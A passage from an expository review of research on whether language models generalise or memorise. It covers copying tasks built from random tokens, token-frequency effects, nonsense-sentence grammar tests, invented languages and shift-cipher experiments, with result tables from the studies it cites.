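Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, built such examples from random tokens. Their main subjects were the ten Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and come with copies saved throughout training. They also tested four of Meta's Llama models. In the simplest task, literal copying, a prompt reads

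"Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids node"

and the correct next token is "struction". The first four tokens form the pattern, "struction" is the target, and "Yolk yes" is filler. The other five tasks are harder.

| Task | What the model must do | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying across random gaps | Copy the target although different random tokens interrupt the pattern each time | Category 40 ids *Garlic right* node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids *total Content* node | struction |
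| Word content | Give the label that goes with a particular token, wherever it appears | 40 ids node -> gluten; … ids Tim yes -> | gluten |
| Word index | Copy the token at a fixed position | 40 ids node -> ids; Tim crane yes -> crane; total mark Yolk -> | mark |
| Token translation | Translate a common word | cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule; dog -> | Hund |
| Counterfactual capitals | Swap two capitals | If we switch the capitals of Canada and Germany, then Canada's capital is Berlin and Germany's capital is | Ottawa |

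The last two tasks also require knowledge from training, since neither "Hund" nor "Ottawa" appears in the prompt. For the other four, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and the combination of tokens is new.

Each figure below is the percentage of 1,000 prompts for which the model gave the correct token the highest probability. The copying tasks use ten-token patterns, and the word-content tasks use two labels.

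| Task | Pythia 14M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 3.0 | 51.8 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Copying across ten-token gaps | 1.1 | 8.7 | 45.2 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Word content, no distracting tokens | 6.5 | 55.2 | 97.5 | 96.4 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Word content, ten distracting tokens | 5.6 | 37.1 | 65.7 | 60.5 | 66.9 | 71.8 |
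| Word index, last of four | 0.0 | 16.2 | 62.6 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 99.1 |
| Word index, second of four | 0.0 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 18.4 | 22.4 | 40.0 |

Pure recall can't produce the results in the first row, because nothing in the training text links the pattern to its target. A model that only recalled text would do no better than guessing. Picking at random among the 21 different tokens in the prompt would score 4.8%, roughly what the smallest models achieve. Models with at least 410 million parameters copy almost perfectly. Niu and colleagues use "memorization" to cover both exact copies and similar word statistics, and random orderings rule out both.

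Pythia 12B does much worse on the tasks in the lower rows. With ten distracting tokens, it gets 66.9% on a task where choosing between the two labels at random would give 50%. When it has to copy the second word of four, it scores 22.4%, less than the 25% it would get by copying one of the four at random. Its accuracy is highest for words at the two ends of the list, whereas a program that copied the token at position n would be equally accurate at every position.

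Even literal copying depends on how much of the pattern the model has seen. With ten filler tokens and a pattern of only one token, Pythia 12B is right 82.2% of the time. This rises to 97.6% with two tokens and 99.9% with ten. The simple two-head circuit for induction needs only one matching token, so it would not produce this difference on its own. A likely explanation is that words in ordinary text often recur without the same word following them, so one match is much weaker evidence of a repeated passage than ten. Training a model to follow instructions can also reduce copying accuracy. On the one-token pattern, Llama-3.1-8B scores 92.0%, while its instruction-trained version scores 39.6%.

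Niu and colleagues say in one place that their results refute those of Golchin and colleagues, and in another that the two are compatible. The second description is fairer, because a model that can learn from random tokens may still recall the answers when the test is a published dataset.

### Rare tokens and more training

If copying were fully symbolic, it would treat all tokens as interchangeable, like variables in algebra. Niu and colleagues tested this by repeating the literal copying task with tokens of different frequency. Counting every token in a training set takes a lot of computation, and Meta has not released Llama's training data, so they estimated frequency from a token's number in the vocabulary. The program that builds the vocabulary adds common character sequences first, so frequent tokens generally have low numbers. They divided the vocabulary into blocks of 1,000 tokens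 and drew the tokens for each prompt from a single block.

Accuracy fell as the token numbers rose, with a correlation of −0.76 for Pythia 12B and between −0.63 and −0.94 for the Llama models over the first 100,000 tokens of Llama's vocabulary. After that, the tokens are rare and mostly non-English, and accuracy dropped sharply. The correlations measure how consistently accuracy fell, but not by how much.

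Saved copies of Pythia 12B show when the difference arose. Through step 512 of training, the model could hardly copy, with at most 0.8% accuracy on the most frequent tokens. By step 1,000 it had begun to copy, but it did far better on common tokens than on rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.95. The gap narrowed until around step 20,000, when the correlation was near −0.7, and then held steady until training ended at step 143,000. The other Pythia models that could do the task had gaps of similar size. Niu and colleagues conclude that neither more training nor a larger model would remove the difference.

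Translation, by contrast, improved gradually with model size and training, with no jump between steps 512 and 1,000. Accuracy on the swapped capitals fluctuated throughout. The sudden appearance of in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues reported may therefore be specific to simple copying. This fits what Şahin and colleagues found when they trained a model not to copy.

The frequency effect counts against the claim that copying works whatever A and B are, but it is not evidence that the model recalls text. Ten tokens drawn from a block of 1,000 can form about 10^30 sequences, so the prompts with common tokens were just as new to the model as those with rare ones. Frequency may not be the whole explanation. Every model was more accurate on a control set of common whole words (98.6% to 99.9%) than on any block of the vocabulary, including the first. The first block should hold the most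 frequent tokens, but many of them are letters, punctuation marks and fragments of words.

A token's vocabulary number is also only a rough stand-in for its frequency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore rebuilt the copying task with controlled frequency bands and drew all 16 different tokens in a prompt from the same band. The rarest band had only 11 usable tokens, too few for the task, so even this design leaves out the rarest tokens.

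### Undertrained embeddings

A model could have a general copying procedure and still fail on rare tokens because it reads them badly, like the misreading model in the addition example. Each token enters the model as a vector called its embedding. In models such as Pythia, training adjusts this vector mainly when the token occurs. A rare token's embedding may therefore remain too weak or too erratic for an attention head to match the token with its earlier occurrence. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) found that the embeddings of rare tokens vary more during training than those of frequent ones.

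In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for severely undertrained tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but almost never appeared in its training text. They selected the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious embeddings, then tested each with prompts that would make the model repeat any normal token. They counted a token as undertrained if the model's probability of repeating it stayed below 1%. They confirmed 556 of 2,540 candidates in Llama 3 8B, but only 14 of 993 in Pythia 6.9B. Pythia has so few because its vocabulary was built from the Pile, the same text the model was trained on.

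Undertrained tokens might well explain Llama's sharp drop after the first 100,000 tokens. Fourteen undertrained tokens can't explain a steady decline across Pythia's whole vocabulary of about 50,000, but milder undertraining could. Land and Bartolo found that in OLMo, another open model, embeddings varied with how often a token had occurred in training at all frequencies, not just among the rarest tokens.

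The strongest evidence against this explanation is that the gap stayed the same between steps 20,000 and 143,000, although that period contained about six times as many occurrences of the average rare token as the first 20,000 steps. Comparing larger models with smaller ones doesn't help test the explanation, because all the Pythia models trained on the same text, so each rare token occurred equally often in their training.

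*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) replaced word embeddings with random vectors in BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words. The sentences had the form "The dog is happy", and a small classifier had to tell the noun from the adjective using the model's internal vectors. With random vectors in place of both words, it could rely only on sentence structure. Its accuracy rose early in the models' training, then fell to chance. The models had briefly learned a procedure that worked for any token, but lost it as they came to rely on what they had learned about particular words.

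Anand and colleagues preserved this ability in a small model trained on an artificial version of the task by resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps. The model then handled unseen tokens almost perfectly. So transformers can learn a procedure that ignores the content of the embeddings, but ordinary training does little to preserve it. Random vectors are a harder test than rare tokens, and Niu and colleagues saw no comparable collapse in copying.

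Poor embeddings can thus explain at least part of the frequency effect without any memorized answers. But the effect could also arise at the output. According to Land and Bartolo, training teaches a model to give very low scores to tokens that are never the right prediction. Training should also lower the scores of rare tokens, though to a lesser degree. A model might then find the correct token in the prompt and still score a more common one higher. That would be a memorized statistic in the sense used here, a stored frequency that interferes with a working procedure. Accuracy on the copying task can't separate the two explanations.

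### Which earlier occurrence a model recalls

Token frequency cannot explain every departure from a symbolic rule. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested what a model predicts after a token that has already appeared several times with a different successor each time. Each prompt repeats one randomly chosen token, puts random filler tokens after each occurrence, and ends with the repeated token. They averaged the model's predictions over about 5,000 such prompts, so every position held, on average, the same mix of common and rare tokens. Any preference for early or late successors therefore had to come from position alone.

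All seven models tested favored tokens that had followed the repeated one, a tendency known as serial recall. Three of the seven were state-space or recurrent models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of relying mainly on attention to earlier tokens. Mistral favored later occurrences of the repeated token and Falcon-Mamba earlier ones, while Gemma's preference shifted from the middle to the end as the number of repetitions grew.

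The effect is small in absolute terms. After ten repetitions, the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B gave each of the ten successors a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 10% if it had split its prediction evenly among them. The same model did poorly on Niu and colleagues' one-token patterns, and here too it had to predict from a single token.

In a second experiment, Bajaj and colleagues placed five three-token sequences in the prompt, 200 random tokens apart. The sequences shared a middle token but had different first and last tokens. Given a better cue, the first two tokens of one sequence, most models assigned the correct third token a higher probability than the third tokens of the other four sequences, which still received some probability. Bajaj and colleagues summarize recall as weakest for sequences in the middle of the prompt, but in their detailed results for four of the models,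 they mainly describe better recall for late sequences.

They also disabled the attention heads with the highest induction scores and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. They did this in four transformers, with four different numbers of heads, and serial recall fell further without the induction heads in 13 of the 16 comparisons. State-space models have no such heads, but a small part of the network seems to serve a similar function. In Mamba, removing the 5% of internal channels that contributed most to serial recall reduced it by 98%, compared with 6% when a random 5% of channels were removed.

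## Invented words and shuffled sentences as tests of grammar

Testing whether a model has learned how a language builds words and sentences requires nonsense that is still grammatical, because random tokens have no grammar. In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko used such nonsense to test children aged about four to seven. She showed them a drawing of a birdlike creature and told them it was a "wug". Then she showed them two and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two ...". Most answered "wugs". They could not have memorized the plural, because Berko had invented the word.

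Other plurals were harder. About nine in ten of the children knew "glasses", but only about a third produced "tasses" from the invented word "tass". Many had evidently learned "glasses" as a word without learning the general rule for adding -es, so a correct plural of a familiar word is weak evidence that a child knows the rule.

The answer "wugs" does not prove that a child has a rule such as "add -s to a noun". A child who forms new plurals by analogy with similar words, such as "bug", "mug" and "rug", will also say "wugs". When a pattern has few exceptions, rules and analogies lead to the same answers.

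### Agreement in meaningless sentences

An English verb agrees with its subject even when other words come between them. A model can often choose the right verb form from word associations alone. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it may choose "bark" only because it has learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed such associations by replacing every content word with a random real word of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".

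They trained recurrent networks, the main type of language model before transformers, on Wikipedia text in four languages. A network passed an item if it gave the correct form ("finds") a higher probability than the incorrect one ("find"), so guessing would score 50%. They also trained networks that processed only five tokens at a time. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Language | Original sentences | Nonsense sentences | Nonsense sentences, five-token window |
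|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 |
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points but stayed well above chance, so the networks did not depend entirely on meaning. Gulordava and colleagues conclude that the networks acquired some deeper grammatical competence. The last column weakens this conclusion for Hebrew and Russian, where a five-token window was nearly enough. Such a window sometimes includes the word that determines the verb's form, and nearby words can give the same information.

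The English result rests on only 41 original sentences of two types. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when a clause separated the subject and verb, but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% when the sentence joined two verbs, as in the example above. The rise is probably due to ambiguity in some of the original sentences.

The networks could also have used a shortcut. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) mentions one that other researchers had proposed, giving every verb the number of the first noun. Replacing the words doesn't block this shortcut, because the new first noun has the same position and number as the old one.

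### Rule or analogy

To separate rules from analogies, a tester needs a pattern with many exceptions. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues found one in English nouns that end in -ity or -ness (*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). Adjectives in -able usually take -ity, as in "availability", and those in -ish take -ness, as in "selfishness". Adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either.

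They generated 50 invented adjectives for each of these four endings, checked that neither possible noun occurred in the Pile, and measured which noun GPT-J considered more probable. They then gave the same adjectives to two much simpler programs that had learned from the adjectives and nouns in the Pile:

- The rule program looks for patterns shared by many words, such as "after -tive, add -ity", and scores each by how often it holds. For a new adjective, it applies the highest-scoring rule that fits.
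- The analogy program has no rules. It stores every known adjective, adds up the new adjective's similarity to those that take -ity and to those that take -ness, and chooses the larger total.

Each program came in two versions, one that counted each distinct word once and one that counted every occurrence. The invented adjective "pepulative" shows how their predictions can differ. The rule program chooses -ity in both versions. Real adjectives ending in -lative also form more nouns with -ity (88) than with -ness (27). But "manipulative" is a close neighbor, and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, against 26 for "manipulativity". The analogy program therefore chooses -ity if it counts each word once, but -ness, as GPT-J did, if it counts every occurrence.

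The table gives the percentage of GPT-J's choices that each program predicted, averaged over 12 prompts.

| Ending | Invented example | Rule, each word once | Rule, every occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | cormasive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
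| -ous | momogorous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

In the first two rows, the programs make identical predictions. The Pile contains 1,502 nouns in -ishness and none in -ishity, so every similar word that the analogy program has stored takes -ness. The program therefore correctly predicts "friquishness", a word it has never seen, without having any rule. A language model that adds the usual ending to a new word may also be relying on similar words rather than a rule.

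In the last two rows, the analogy program predicts GPT-J best when it counts every occurrence of a word, but does worse than both versions of the rule program when it counts each word once. Even when it counts every occurrence, its lead over the better rule program for -ive is 2.6 points, which is not statistically significant. The best program still gets about three choices in ten wrong, while guessing would get five wrong. These results favor analogy only slightly.

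Hofmann and colleagues also argue from real words. They reason that if GPT-J formed regular nouns by rule, it should be equally confident about frequent and rare ones. For every ending they tested, it was more confident about nouns that occurred over 100 times in the Pile than about those that occurred ten times or fewer. They conclude that it handles none of the endings by rule.

This probably goes too far. A model could store frequent nouns and still have a rule for new ones, or it could apply a rule to every noun but read rare words less reliably, like the misreading model in the addition example. But the frequency effect was larger for endings whose nouns were more evenly split between -ity and -ness. Analogy would predict this, while poor reading alone does not obviously explain it.

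People seem to use analogy too, but differently from the models. When 22 native speakers judged the invented adjectives, the analogy program that counted each word once matched their majority choices best, at 76% for -ive and 64% for -ous. GPT-4 matched 44% and 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the models' reliance on how often each word occurs, whereas people rely on how many different words follow a pattern.

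### Training on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on books and Wikipedia after shuffling every sentence so that no word kept its position. They then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on examples from each benchmark in normal word order.

The shuffled model scored on average only 3.3 points below a model trained on normal text. The gap was within 0.3 points on judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. On PAWS, a paraphrase test designed to require word order by pairing sentences that use nearly the same words, accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 89.7%. Information about which words occur together mattered much more. A model trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency scored 18 points below the normal model.

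Either the benchmarks hardly required word order, or the models learned what they needed during fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues tested this by shuffling the fine-tuning examples too. Accuracy fell only slightly on the Quora questions and one other test, but noticeably on the rest, so both explanations are partly right. Under either explanation, a high score on these benchmarks was not evidence that a model had learned grammar from its original training text, though many researchers had treated it as such.

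Tests without fine-tuning gave a different result. When the models had to choose between singular and plural verbs in real sentences, accuracy was 91.2% after normal training and 59.0% after shuffled training. This nearly complete loss of subject-verb agreement was not visible in the benchmark average. On the nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, however, the two models scored 68.7% and 68.1%, with standard deviations above 11 points, so that test, as used here, could not distinguish between them.

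The shuffling was also less thorough than it seemed. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, 2022) point out that some earlier work shuffled words before splitting them into tokens. This kept the pieces of a long word together in the right order, so a model could still learn something about order from them. Even when the shuffling came after the splitting, some information about order survived, because a sentence's length is statistically related to the words it contains. They also found that many language tasks outside the GLUE benchmark, which supplied most of Sinha and colleagues' tests, require knowledge of word order, often more than a model can learn from fine-tuning.

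### Recovering meaning from invented words

In "Jabberwocky" text, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, invented words replace the content words but the grammar remains. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) asked models to translate such text back into English. One passage came from a sports article that had appeared the same day, so it could not have been in the training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "he had 88 receptions for 884 yards", which almost exactly matches the article. It also recovered a $12 million contract but named the wrong two football teams.

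Those errors suggest that the model did not recall the article. It must have used the structure of the sentences together with what it had learned about football, including the typical numbers in football statistics. This behavior is hard to classify as either a learned algorithm or memorized statistics. The model has a general ability to combine clues in new text, but many of the clues are useful only because of associations it has stored.

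Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 150 passages of fiction, screenplays and transcribed speech. They scored each translation by the similarity of its embedding to that of the original, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between a translation and a random passage of the same genre. They report that base models, which are trained only on next-token prediction, could not do the task at all, and that only models trained to reason did it well.

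Memory helped in some cases. The only near-perfect score, 0.99, was for a passage from *Great Expectations*. Lupyan and Yang also compared nine passages from sources known to be in the training data with nine unpublished student essays on the same topics. The passages averaged 0.69 and the essays 0.61. The difference was not statistically significant, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The model can recover a text's meaning without having seen the text before, since one essay scored 0.92, while the Wikipedia passage paired with it scored 0.54.

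### What the nonsense leaves in

Nonsense has to keep some real language to be grammatical. In a traditional example, "The gostak distims the doshes", a reader can tell from the word "the" and the endings that doshes can be counted and that a gostak can distim them. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) built its test sentences this way, giving invented words standard English endings.

Lupyan and Yang measured how much such leftovers contribute by removing them from their 150 passages.

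| Version of the passage | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Every content word replaced with "BLANK" | 0.592 |
| Standard Jabberwocky | 0.589 |
| Punctuation simplified | 0.560 |
| Auxiliary verbs also replaced | 0.558 |
| Auxiliary verbs and prepositions also replaced | 0.499 |
| Capital letters and numerals removed | 0.476 |

The invented words themselves contributed nothing on average, since the model did just as well with "BLANK", which doesn't show when a word is repeated. Capital letters and numerals mattered most. Removing them eliminated about 70% of the model's advantage over the baseline for unrelated passages, assuming that baseline stayed at 0.43. Capitals mark names, and numerals can identify a topic, as in the football example. A researcher who left them in and credited the whole result to grammar would overestimate its role.

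Tokenization can also reintroduce natural statistics. Most invented words reach a model as several familiar pieces. If "friquish" ends in the token "ish", the model can use what it has learned about that token. This helps if the ending is relevant, but other pieces can mislead the model. With one of the 12 prompts, GPT-J preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity", which Hofmann and colleagues attribute to the letters before -ish. Splitting may also have affected their main comparison. They summed the log-probabilities of each noun's tokens, so a noun that splits into rarer pieces could score lower for reasons unrelated to rules or analogies. Random names in planning problems are split into pieces too.

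*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (Mita, Someya and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much models depend on content words by comparing the losses of models trained on ordinary text with those of models trained on text with random content words. Some of the gap is unavoidable because no model can predict a randomly chosen word, but differences in the gap between models are informative. The gap was smaller for models first trained briefly on artificial sequences with a sentence-like structure than for models first trained on sequences of matching brackets.

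It is still uncertain how far results on nonsense carry over to natural sentences. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found considerable overlap between the neurons that models need to judge natural sentences and those they need to judge Jabberwocky, which is encouraging. But in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) found that different models' internal representations agreed less on Jabberwocky than on natural sentences. A result on nonsense from one model may therefore not hold for another.

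### Languages that exist only in the prompt

A constructed language can remove more of these leftovers if its vocabulary is also new. Esperanto doesn't meet this condition because its words come from European languages. *ConlangBench* (2026) trained models to translate eight constructed languages and reports that those based on natural languages started with relatively high scores, probably because the models had already learned related words.

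In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested the view that language models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together. They described invented languages to models in plain English, without examples, and chose rules that required output that would be very improbable in ordinary text. They used four models, one of them in two settings, and collected 50 outputs for each task and setting.

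One task was to write a story using rare pairs of letters as the building blocks of a new language. As a control, another prompt listed the same pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In GPT-4o's stories, rare pairs made up a median of 56.6% of all letter pairs in the first case and 0.2% in the second. The presence of the pairs in the prompt can't alone explain the difference. The Llama model, which was not trained to follow instructions, did not reliably distinguish the two prompts.

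Two translation tasks had answer keys. The first had about 15 rules for vocabulary, tense, word order and other features, and its answers used ordinary letters. The second had about 17 rules, and its answers were mostly digits and punctuation marks and shared no characters with the prompt. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and average two measures, exact matches and closeness to the key.

| Model | Answers in letters | Answers in digits and punctuation |
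|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning switched on | 0.380 | 0.366 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning switched off | 0.320 | 0.183 |
| GPT-4o | 0.287 | 0.144 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.209 | 0.122 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.196 | 0.010 |

With reasoning switched on, Qwen's score barely fell on the second task, and its output occasionally matched an answer key exactly. In the other four settings, scores fell by at least 40%. On a separate measure of how closely the output resembled the key, the median on the second task was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for OLMo and Llama. All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

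The exact matches are strong evidence against the view that Zimmerman and colleagues tested. They searched eight large training corpora for phrases from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. But that view is extreme, and rejecting it doesn't explain how the models follow the rules. The tasks also test whether a model can apply a grammar explained to it, which is different from having learned one from text.

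Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar tokenization accounts for part of the difficulty. A string of digits and punctuation breaks into many more tokens than English text of the same length, so the model must make more predictions, using tokens in unfamiliar roles. They ranked seven tasks by how finely a sample answer split into tokens, and the order was similar to the ranking by score. The story in rare letter pairs had only one main rule, but it scored lower than tasks that had two or three rules and produced mostly normal English.

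This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one sample answer per task and the tasks used different scoring methods. The second translation task also had more rules than the first. A model may fail it because it got the rules wrong, or because it got them right but could not write the answer in such unfamiliar tokens. Using ordinary English words as the symbols would make the answers easier to write, but would also bring back the associations that the invented language was meant to remove.

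## Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. To decode a message, the reader counts the same number of places back. A tester can make the rule more or less familiar by changing the number of places, while keeping the alphabet and the message the same.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Message | meet at noon |
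| Shift 13 | zrrg ng abba |
| Shift 12 | yqqf mf zaaz |

Decoding a shift cipher means counting each letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Counting back 13 places from Z or 12 places from Y gives M. The two shifts are equally hard to decode, but shift 13, known as rot-13, is over 100 times as common as shift 12 in web text because people on forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. A model with a general procedure should decode both equally well, so a gap in accuracy between them measures how much the model depends on what was frequent in its training text.

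A model could show such a gap without having stored whole messages if it had learned only the 26 letter pairs for shift 13. Those pairs would let it decode any text at that shift, even random letters, but no text at shift 12. This would still be a learned algorithm, though for a narrow class of inputs. Shift 13 also has an advantage unrelated to frequency, because 13 is half of 26 and counting forward therefore gives the same letter as counting back. A model that confuses the two directions still gets the right answer.

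### Common tasks and probable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that a model trained on web text would do better on common tasks and on tasks whose answers are probable text, even when only one answer is correct. To test the first prediction, they enciphered 100 sentences from a news site at each of the 25 shifts. They told the model the shift and gave it one worked example. To test the second, they kept the shift at 13 and made the sentences less probable. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then, with the words shuffled, "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

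| Shift | Sentences | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 82% |
| 3 | Ordinary | 76% |
| 13 | Ordinary | 51% |
| 2 | Ordinary | 2% |
| Each of the other 21 | Ordinary | Under 3% |
| 13 | Shuffled | 13% |

The first five rows show the effect of task frequency. Shifts 1, 3 and 13 are the three most common in C4, a large collection of web text. Neither difficulty nor confusion about direction can explain why GPT-4 succeeded at shift 3 and failed at shift 2. The third and last rows use the same cipher and show the effect of answer probability. GPT-4 scored 38 points lower in the last row, where the answers are less probable.

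GPT-4 did better at shifts 1 and 3 than at shift 13, even though shift 13 is by far the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents from C4, since shift 13 appears mostly in forum posts and the other two in explanations of ciphers. A model probably also learns more about a cipher from an explanation than from a forum post with a coded spoiler.

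A comparison of sorting tasks suggests that greater difficulty alone doesn't explain lower accuracy on rare versions of a task. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in C4. For lists of numbers, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which are mentioned with similar frequency in C4.

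McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of answer probability with Bayes' rule. The best answer is the message that maximizes

P(ciphertext | message) × P(message).

In a cipher, only the correct message has a nonzero first factor, so the second should not matter. But if the model is unsure of its decoding, several messages remain possible, and it will favor the one that is most probable as English. McCoy, Yao and colleagues give an example in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version of the study. When the encoded message said that names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed".

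"Chanted" and "changed" differ by one letter. Suppose a decoder misreads one letter in ten, with each of the 25 wrong letters equally likely. The ciphertext then favors "chanted", the correct word, by 0.9 to 0.004, or 225 to 1. If "changed" is 1,000 times as probable in that sentence, it is still the more likely answer overall, by more than 4 to 1. If the decoder misreads only one letter in a hundred, the ciphertext favors "chanted" by 2,475 to 1, which is enough to make it the more likely answer. A more reliable decoder therefore depends less on which word is more probable in the sentence.

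At a rare shift, the model may get almost no information from the ciphertext, which leaves only the second factor. GPT-4 turned a sentence about something not planned from the beginning into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" at shift 12, and a sentence about a university professor into the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy at shift 10. The journal version also tested Claude 3, which decoded some rare shifts well, but its accuracy still spiked at shift 13 and was significantly lower at shift 12.

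### A model trained to reason

OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on a preview version of o1. Its accuracy on shift ciphers rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

Task frequency had a much smaller effect on o1. When the answers were probable sentences, o1 did about equally well at shifts 13 and 12, and it did worse at shift 12 only when the answers had medium or low probability. Because two tasks can differ in difficulty even when accuracy is near 100% on both, McCoy and colleagues also compared the length of o1's reasoning, which OpenAI disclosed although it hid the content. The model used more tokens on improbable answers, and far more at shift 12 than at shift 13 even where accuracy was nearly the same.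 The rare cipher was apparently harder for o1, but the model could compensate by reasoning for longer.

### Three influences in one model

Written reasoning also makes it possible to compare a model's steps with its final answer. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, gave GPT-4 single seven-letter words and asked it to decode them one letter at a time. They expected a different pattern from each way of solving the task:

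- Exact use of the rule would give 100% accuracy everywhere.
- Noisy use of the rule would give lower accuracy when each letter required more counting.
- Memorization would give a peak at shift 13.
- Reliance on probability would give higher accuracy on real words such as "mariner" than on strings such as "xcbrouw".

The last three patterns appeared together. Accuracy fell from shift 1 to shift 12, then recovered toward shift 25, which a model can decode by moving each letter one place forward. Accuracy also peaked at shift 13 and was higher for probable words throughout. In a regression, answer probability, shift frequency and the amount of counting all had significant effects.

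Comparing the steps with the answers helps separate these influences. Each column of the table shows the number of words out of 100. The steps count as wrong if they spell anything other than the correct word.

| Steps and final answer | Shift 4, probable | Shift 4, improbable | Shift 13, probable | Shift 13, improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 19 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Steps right, answer wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
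| Steps wrong, answer right | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 78 | 29 | 65 |
| All right answers | 53 | 8 | 70 | 26 |

At shift 4, GPT-4's answers were consistent with a preference for probable text. When its steps were wrong, it still reached the correct answer in 34 of 74 cases if that answer was a probable word, but in only 1 of 79 if it was improbable. For improbable words, it also wrote a different answer two thirds of the time when its steps were correct.

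That preference cannot explain the last column, where GPT-4 recovered from wrong steps 19 times although the answers were nonsense. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at shift 13 it had also learned to go directly from ciphertext to answer, from the many examples online. The counts don't show how far off the wrong steps were, so some of the difference might arise because the wrong steps at shift 13 were closer to correct. But the steps were right less often at shift 13 than at shift 4, as expected if counting is noisy, so the peak at 13 did not come from better steps.

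Writing out the steps still helped. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the level without any steps. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect at every shift when the task used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the required arithmetic but did not apply it reliably to letters.

### Ciphers with invented words

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tried to remove the advantage a model gets from knowing English. They had models encode and decode 25 ordinary phrases, such as "good deeds bring joy", and 25 strings of invented words, such as "olksad twuqwej", at shifts 3, 6, 9 and 12. GPT-4o did best of the models they tested in full. These are its results with the most open-ended prompt at three of the shifts.

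| Task | Phrases | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Ordinary | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding | Invented | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding | Ordinary | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding | Invented | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Musawi and Lu attribute GPT-4o's advantage on ordinary phrases to contamination, arguing that the model memorized the coded forms of certain words. The encoding results at shift 3 support this explanation. GPT-4o correctly encoded 16 of the 25 ordinary phrases but only one of the invented ones. A preference for probable English cannot help with this task, because the correct output is gibberish for both kinds of phrase.

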